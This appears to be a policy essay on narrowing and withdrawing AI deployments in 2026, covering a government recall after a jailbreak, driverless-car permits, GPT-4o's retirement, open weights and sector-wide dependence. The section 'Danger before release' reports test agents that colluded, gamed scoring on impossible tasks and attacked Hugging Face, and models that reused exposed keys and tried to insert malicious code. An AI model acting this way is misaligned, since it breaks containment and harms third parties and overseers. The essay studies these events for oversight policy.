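Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the reported jailbreak mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that such a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

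The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question. Much weaker models could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. Anthropic also says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the account of the testers' opinion also comes from Anthropic.

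Officials had less evidence that Friday. They couldn't know whether this jailbreak was an isolated case or the first of many, and Anthropic had been saying for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. A pause over the weekend would have disrupted customers little, since they had had the model for only three days. But 90 minutes was hardly enough time to examine the claim, and nobody had set a standard for when a jailbreak should lead to a recall. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

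On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a named list of organisations. DW quotes Anthropic describing them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier against the reported technique.

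In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

### Fast but not selective

Anthropic shut down Fable a little over four and a half hours after the order, which is quick for a product with so many users. But it couldn't tell a foreign intelligence officer from a novelist in Ohio, so it couldn't limit the shutdown to the people the order covered, and the novelist lost access too.

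Anthropic could withdraw access selectively when it knew who its users were. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to cut off one global telecommunications company from Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. The letter of 26 June was also practical because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to check which organisation was using the model but not the nationality of each employee.

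Identity checks would have helped only partly. A revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July, lets Anthropic ask consumers to verify their age or identity, which Techzine reports could involve government ID and biometric data. The policy doesn't apply to business accounts, where nationality is harder to check because a customer's internal tools may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people, in case a government later wants them separated by nationality, would also greatly reduce their privacy and attract thieves.

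Narrowing by ability seems more promising. The dispute ended that way, with the new classifier blocking the technique for everyone, whatever their nationality. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of blocked questions about basic biology.

Anthropic needed about two weeks to reach that point. If it had already built a cruder switch that sent every request to look for flaws in code to Opus 4.8, it could have turned the switch on that Friday afternoon. That would have annoyed many programmers but not affected the novelist. Officials might have refused the offer, but without the switch, the two sides were arguing over whether to keep the whole model up or take it down.

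### Driverless cars in California

California has had more time to work out how to narrow a deployment. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. A company must also specify the conditions its cars will operate in, such as area, road type and weather. Robotaxi companies need further approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and according to Covington (2026), the DMV's 2026 rules did not change that requirement.

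The permit stages filter companies out. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

In August 2023, the commission let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run its paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

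On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to KQED, the DMV cited the safety risk and also said Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision.

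Halving the fleet was a reasonable response to blocked streets, since half as many cars would block roughly half as many streets. It did not change how each car behaved after a collision. Similarly, if the fault is in an AI model, a developer that halves the number of users leaves the remaining users exposed to it.

The suspension was also partial, since Cruise could still operate its cars with a human safety driver, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). In effect, the DMV sent Cruise back to the first stage. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company.

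Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 gave the DMV the powers it had lacked. It can now limit a company's fleet size, area, hours, speed or type of road, keep its cars off the road in certain weather, or require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. By the California State Assembly's count, the DMV had taken action against only two companies since driverless testing began. The new powers should make it quicker to act, because a regulator that can only shut a company down will often prefer to wait.

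The California DMV's new rules also set time limits (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. It must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

Before moving up a stage, a company now has to complete 50,000 test miles in ordinary vehicles or 500,000 in heavy ones. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious incident shows only that the rate is probably below one in about 17,000 miles. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At one per 17,000 miles, it would have had more than 3,600 serious incidents. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out bad systems but can't show that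 a good one is safe at scale, which makes the power to narrow a deployment afterwards more important.

Stopping a system can be dangerous too. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Companies must now report each time a driverless car gets stuck and needs rescuing, and for how many minutes it was stuck. If an AI agent loses access to its model halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new bank, some employees could be paid twice and others not at all. The developer needs a safe way to stop the agent, such as having it finish the current payment, record what remains and hand the list to a person.

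Self-driving cars are easier to restrict than software in one respect, because each car is always in one place and its operator can limit where it drives. An AI developer can't restrict a model by neighbourhood, but at launch it could specify the permissions, domains and number of daily sessions it has approved, and make sure it can restrict each one separately later.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

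Users can obstruct a withdrawal that is technically simple, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers protested so strongly, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and some preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. The first reason reflects dependence, which time and practical help can usually address. The second reflects attachment, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes in some users, and a longer notice period may only give them longer to dread the date.

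OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o, more carefully. It let users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 choose a friendlier tone or more enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. OpenAI reported that, by the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

If 300 million people use ChatGPT on a given day, the 0.1 percent still amounts to 300,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it was probably higher.

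Even then, OpenAI narrowed access to GPT-4o without withdrawing it. The model remained available through the API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so other companies' apps could keep using it. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that OpenAI also lets organisations temporarily switch on some older models while they adapt. These arrangements suit an ordinary retirement, but they would be a bad way to deal with a model that was hurting people.

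The protest over GPT-4o's retirement doesn't prove that users could have stopped an urgent safety recall. OpenAI retired the model because few people used it and it had better replacements, and a company can give way more easily when doing so won't cause serious harm. Users might also have accepted the loss more readily if OpenAI had shown them evidence of danger. The sycophantic update of April 2025 had been easy to withdraw because users had only just received it.

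Some faults make people want to keep a model. If a companion chatbot harms lonely people by encouraging them to rely on it, the users it harms most may protest the most when it is withdrawn. Withdrawing it overnight could also hurt them. A developer might do better to limit daily hours first and introduce a replacement that is kind but less flattering, with a person available for users in distress. The developer should plan this before launch, when it can still limit how attached users become.

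Regular retirements may reduce customers' dependence on any one model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. Customers who expect to lose their model every few months have a reason to build software that can switch to another. The constant change is expensive for them, though, and it does little to help a whole industry that depends on one supplier.

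### Why nobody can recall open weights

These measures do not work on weights that people have already downloaded. As Toh and Jain point out, the developer can no longer update the safeguards on those copies or retire them, and may not know what users have done with them.

Even a determined effort to get people to delete a model they've downloaded wouldn't change much. If 100,000 people have downloaded it and the developer persuades 99 percent of them to delete it, 1,000 people still have copies, and any one of them could upload it again.

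The developer can still address mistakes that users want fixed. If the model gives wrong drug doses, a hospital that runs its own copy will probably install the corrected version. But somebody who uses the model to write malware has no reason to install an update that would make it refuse.

The strongest argument for open weights is that nobody can take them away. Sobhan reports that after the June recall, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. A hospital in Lyon that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it even if an American company quarrels with the American government. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, people who loved it could have kept it too.

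This protection is worth having when the worst misuse of a model is tolerable. For the most dangerous models, the risks outweigh the benefits, because it also keeps the U.S. government from withdrawing an attacker's copy. Developers of hosted models could address some of the hospital's concern by promising in the contract to withdraw a model only for stated safety reasons and to keep a fallback available, but they couldn't promise much about government orders.

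### A checklist for narrowing a deployment

Testing whether a deployment can be narrowed is better than asking the developer, because few companies will admit they have lost control of their product. These tests suit a hosted model and could take place before each expansion.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can the developer cut off one customer and nobody else? | Do it to a volunteer, including any access through cloud resellers |
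| Can it turn off one ability for everyone? | Turn it off for an hour, then count the requests that got through and the harmless ones it blocked |
| Can it separate the groups it might need to separate? | Sort 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and check the results |
| Is the fallback good enough? | Have the largest customers work with it for a day |
| Do the contracts allow it? | Look for any promise that would delay a safety withdrawal or make it expensive |
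| Can somebody decide at 3 am on a Sunday? | Phone that person at 3 am on a Sunday |
| Can agents stop safely? | Interrupt a sample of them halfway through test tasks and inspect what they leave behind |
| What would justify restoring access? | Write the conditions down before they are needed |
| Does anyone outside the developer's control have the weights? | If so, treat those copies as permanent |
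| How long does a withdrawal take? | Time it |

For the last test, the clock should start when the named person gives the order and stop when the last request fails, including requests through resellers. The developer should separately record how long the decision took. On 12 June, more than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the order, nearly as long as the shutdown took, so faster software would have shortened only about half of the total delay.

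How fast is fast enough depends on how widely people use the model. If it handles S sessions a day and a fraction r of them cause harm, a withdrawal that takes W days will allow about S × r × W more incidents. A developer that can tolerate m incidents during the withdrawal therefore needs

W ≤ m / (S × r)

In the earlier example, a model had 100 million sessions a day, and a clean trial had shown only that the incident rate was probably below one in 47,000. If the true rate were that high, a shutdown as slow as Anthropic's would allow about 400 more incidents. The developer would have to finish the shutdown in under 14 minutes to keep the number to 20.

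The time allowed for withdrawal shrinks as use grows, so a time that was fine for the last stage may be too slow for the next. Customers who have built more on the model may also take longer to move. The developer should therefore repeat the drill at every gate and use the result to limit expansion. If its best time is five hours, and it can accept no more than 20 incidents at that rate, it should stop expanding at about 4.5 million sessions a day until it can withdraw the model faster.

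## When gates fail to keep later change possible

People could still lose the ability to change course even if a model passes every drill in that checklist. The damage might happen inside the company, before the first gate. A rival might publish something just as powerful, which the developer can't withdraw. Customers might come to depend on AI in general, even if they could drop any one model. And the organisations that get a new model first might fight to keep it.

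### Danger before release

On 9 July 2026, after two weeks of government review, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. Two days later, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including Sol and one that it used only internally, and had meant to keep the agents apart.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

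Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training. The numbers may therefore be a little off, but the main finding hardly depends on them.

No condition on public release could have prevented the attack. Even a gate before staff use would have come too late, because the agents misbehaved during the kind of test that such a gate relies on. Developers therefore need strong containment in place before they test a model, when they know least about what it can do.

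Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Outside testers run the same risk. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

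### OpenAI's August pauses

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

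OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) eleven days later. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also said that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the biggest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

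The pauses are encouraging in one way. A company can stop an internal model without moving customers off it, so this should be the easiest stage at which to change course. But only OpenAI could decide whether to pause and when to resume.

A developer can also become dependent on its own models. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If OpenAI then found a fault common to all its models, switching them off would also disable most of its security. The company would be wise to keep enough human staff and simple software to secure itself for a few weeks without them.

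### Models that never leave the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) anticipated much of this in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. They argued that internal models might well have weaker safeguards than public ones, because safeguards often make a model less capable and do less for a company's reputation and sales if no customer will use the model. Internal models might also have much broader permissions, such as access to the code that trains their successors. They acknowledged having little public evidence about what companies did internally, but the events of 2026 have provided some.

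Laws often do little to control AI models used inside the companies that develop them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the EU's rules, laws in California and New York, and a federal bill from 2025. The federal bill could not have been enforced against a model that stayed inside the company. The two state laws cover internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and no independent party checks what companies report.

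Kwon and Casper also point out that an internal model may never have a launch. Staff can retrain it on Monday and connect it to another system on Wednesday, so there is no obvious moment for a gate. The answer may be to attach the gate to permissions, so that a company requires a new decision whenever a model gets the right to start training runs, change its own monitoring or reach the internet, however small the change looks.

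By November, some people wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models far more powerful than anything on sale that had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

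Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is correct. An internal-only rule stops criminals from opening an account to use the model, but it doesn't prevent theft or harmful actions the model might take on its own. It also denies access to customers and outside researchers who might have noticed a problem. And a company that can't sell its best model has more reason to use it heavily in its own research.

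The best reply to this objection is that gates can start earlier. OpenAI now has one before broad internal use and accepts that its safeguards must cover development as well as deployment. This answers much of the objection, provided outsiders can check it. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, with deep access to the company. According to The Decoder, a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a quicker first report would have to inform any decision about whether to resume work.

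### How long the head start lasts

Gates also provide less extra time when other developers are close behind. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking and by slightly less in general capability.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, August 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
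| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The AISI figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October figure and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model at hacking. The general estimate comes from Epoch AI's broader index of abilities.

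If these averages held, an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by about October or November. It could well take longer, because Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend. The estimates also rest on benchmarks. They compare models that outsiders can test, so the gap between open models and the best internal ones is presumably wider.

The lag before an equally good open model appears limits what a longer gate can achieve. Suppose vetted defenders get a model in January and an open model matches it in July. If the developer waits until October to give the public access, the defenders still have only six months before capable attackers catch up. The extra three months hold back only attackers who can't run an open model themselves.

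Once an open model has caught up with a hosted one, withdrawing the hosted model no longer takes the ability away from anyone determined to have it. The developer can still correct its own product, but another company's decision has removed society's option of doing without the ability.

Attackers don't need to wait for the best models, either. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

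The NCSC found that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. These attacks don't prove that gates on the strongest models have failed, since a gate on Mythos could not have stopped someone from using a weaker model to try old techniques on ten thousand companies. The illegal resellers are a more direct problem for gating, because they sell access to hosted models to people the developer would have turned away.

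### The rival clause

Competition can also weaken the gate itself. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this to mean that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

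Anthropic has used similar reasoning. It had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. It now argues in its policy that one developer pausing while less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to write malware that a free model will write protects few people. But this reasoning doesn't work for a model that exceeds its instructions. If a rival sells an agent that sometimes wipes its customers' files, a second such agent will wipe more. The reasoning also fails for dependence, because a hospital that relies too much on one company's model is no safer when another hospital relies too much on someone else's.

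The clause is also risky when several companies adopt it. One careless release could lower the standard at every other developer, and each could then cite the others as justification. A better version would apply only to misuse, require evidence that the rival's system is as capable, and restore the old requirement if the rival withdrew its system.

So far, OpenAI's actions have been better than its clause. It slowed down in August even though its main rival saw no need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But two weeks is a short delay, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the work had needed six months and a competitor had started taking its customers.

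### Was the time used?

A temporary advantage is worth having if people use it. Lehane writes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the present a "defenders window", a period in which AI can help secure important systems before attackers have the same abilities.

Software makers seem to have used the window. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation at that point. Gating can't account for all of those repairs, since many people were looking for flaws with models that anyone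 could use.

But a patch protects only those who install it. The attacks the NCSC described three weeks later succeeded largely against organisations that had neglected basic security. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, had warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses very little by accidentally breaking a system, but it would be a disaster for a hospital if an agent installing updates at noon broke the system that holds its patients' records.

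The companies that write software therefore used the time well, but those that run it did much less well. A developer planning a head start should count the machines that have the repairs installed rather than the number of repairs. If a supplier fixes 95 percent of the flaws that a new model can find, but only 60 percent of customers install the fixes within six months, only 57 percent of the original openings are closed. Finding and fixing the last 5 percent of flaws would raise this to 60 percent, whereas getting 90 percent of customers to update would raise it to about 86 percent. Finding flaws currently gets much more publicity than installing fixes.

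### Dependence that no single gate detects

Each expansion can also pass its own test while the total deployment grows too large to reverse. Suppose five companies each sell a system that checks prescriptions, and each has 30 hospital customers in the same region. Before every expansion, each company tests whether its hospitals could switch to another supplier within two days, and all five pass every time.

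Meanwhile, each of the 150 hospitals has laid off the four pharmacists who used to do the checking. Then somebody discovers that all five systems miss the same dangerous drug combination because they learned from the same flawed research. Switching suppliers doesn't help, and the region suddenly needs 600 pharmacists.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this sort of reasoning to society as a whole. It assumes that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work, which gives workers, soldiers and taxpayers influence even where nobody asks for their opinion.

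If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Someone without wages has less to spend, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI may also act on bad incentives more effectively than people did, for example by selling harmful products to those least able to resist.

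The paper argues that people might notice they are losing influence and still fail to stop it, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades. A firm or country that holds back risks losing to a competitor that doesn't. People might eventually be unable to regain control, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

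This argument rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurements. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, through a great deal of automation. The paper argues that AI is different because it could replace human thinking in almost every kind of job, leaving people no new work to move into. That may be right, but it hasn't happened yet.

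*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because AI needs power stations, chip factories and a working financial system, and a society whose institutions were failing its people might not keep them all running. A crisis halfway through could also prompt people to take back control. But it would be unwise to rely on one, and by then the people who could do the work without AI, such as pharmacists, might have retired.

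### A gate on the total

A gate on cumulative scope would have to ask about a whole sector.

| A gate for one model asks | A gate on the total would ask |
|---|---|
| Could each customer return to the old model? | Could the sector do its essential work without any AI model? |
| How many customers does the model have? | How many organisations use any model for this job, and how many share the same one? |
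| Does a person approve this agent's important actions? | What share of the sector's important decisions do people still make? |
| How much can this agent spend? | How much do all agents spend without anyone's approval? |

The last two rows adapt measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest for the economy. They also propose tracking AI's share of GDP, its role in courts and lawmaking, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These figures would reveal a trend, but not when to stop, and the paper lists the critical thresholds among the questions that still need research.

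For a sector, at least, it is possible to set a limit. Let hᵢ be the hours of skilled work a week that organisation i would need if it lost its AI systems, and R the hours that the region could find at short notice. The limit is then

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ R

In the example, each hospital would need four pharmacists working 40 hours a week, or 160 hours in total, so the 150 hospitals would need 24,000 hours a week. If overtime and retired staff could supply 4,000 of those hours, the region could support only 25 hospitals without AI. A regulator that applied the limit strictly would have stopped the expansion at the 25th hospital.

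That seems much too strict. Hospitals can't do without electricity for long either, and nobody wants to limit their number to those that could manage without it. The sensible requirement is to keep enough people to do the part of the work where a mistake would be worst. If a tenth of the checks involve very dangerous drugs, each hospital needs 16 hours of cover, and all 150 together need 2,400 hours. The region could then let them all use the systems, as long as its pharmacists stayed in practice.

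No developer could operate this gate, because none of the five knows how many hospitals the others supply. A health regulator could, if every supplier had to report its customers and a sample of hospitals spent a day each year working without AI. The hospitals would complain about the cost, with some justification. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to be mostly stopgaps, because people try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs. But a stopgap that keeps even 60 pharmacists in practice, enough to cover those 2,400 hours, is still useful while the software may have undiscovered faults.

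Influence on opinion is harder to gate. In the same April 2025 revision that introduced the rival clause, OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion before release and said it would rely on its terms of use and on monitoring instead. One outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate in advance. If so, companies have to monitor for it after release, and somebody has to combine their results. A slight political slant in one chatbot may not matter much, but it could matter a great deal if the five most popular ones shared it.

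### Power for those admitted first

Staged release gives an advantage to whoever gets access first. Suppose a bank gets a new model eight months before its rivals and uses it to win a third of their customers. If the developer then gave the other banks access, the first bank would lose its advantage. If a regulator restricted the model, the bank would lose a tool it has built its business around. The bank therefore has good reason to oppose either change, and more money to spend on opposing it than it had before.

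The company that builds a model is its first user. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. They worry most about a developer that uses its best models to automate its own research, because this could turn a small lead into a very large one. If the leading company is four months ahead and AI lets it do research 50 percent faster than its rivals, it would be ten months ahead after a year, measured by the rivals' pace. It might also stop selling its best models to keep competitors from learning from them, and then neither voters nor officials would know how far ahead it was.

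Some of Mills' sources favour something close to this. They would keep the most capable models inside the top AI companies and let everyone else benefit through products for business, science and other fields. The case for this is strong when a model might help someone start an epidemic. But the public would have to trust a few executives with abilities that nobody else has, and keep trusting them after they have become much more powerful.

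The evidence that early users will block later changes is still mostly indirect. Companies have often lobbied to protect a profitable position, and ChatGPT's subscribers got GPT-4o back by protesting. But Anthropic made its strongest hacking model easier to access during 2026, when it could have kept its first partners' advantage.

Wide access has its own dangers, some of them worse. If 200 vetted companies have a model that can break into power grids, a few employees might abuse it, but the developer has their names and can cut them off. If everybody has the weights, some attackers will have them too, and the developer can't cut them off. Wide access also wouldn't make people equal, because someone who can afford to run 10,000 agents will get far more out of the same model than someone who can afford one.

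For hacking, a short period of privileged access therefore seems the lesser evil, particularly because open models will end it within a year or so. An advantage in AI research is more worrying because it could grow faster than rivals can catch up.

Developers can make early access easier to end. They could give it a fixed expiry date, so that partners have to justify an extension rather than outsiders having to justify a change. They could admit at least two competitors in each industry, who will watch each other. They could also hold back only the dangerous ability, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with hacking, so that the early partners' advantage stays narrow.

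None of this limits the developer itself. Stix and colleagues propose rules on which employees may use the strongest internal models and for what, with a board to oversee the rules. They also want companies to tell the relevant government agencies what those models can do before using them internally, perhaps in return for energy supplies and help with security. This would be clearly better than secrecy, but a government with early access to a powerful model may become as reluctant to give it up as any bank, so the company should also have to inform a legislative committee that includes the opposition.
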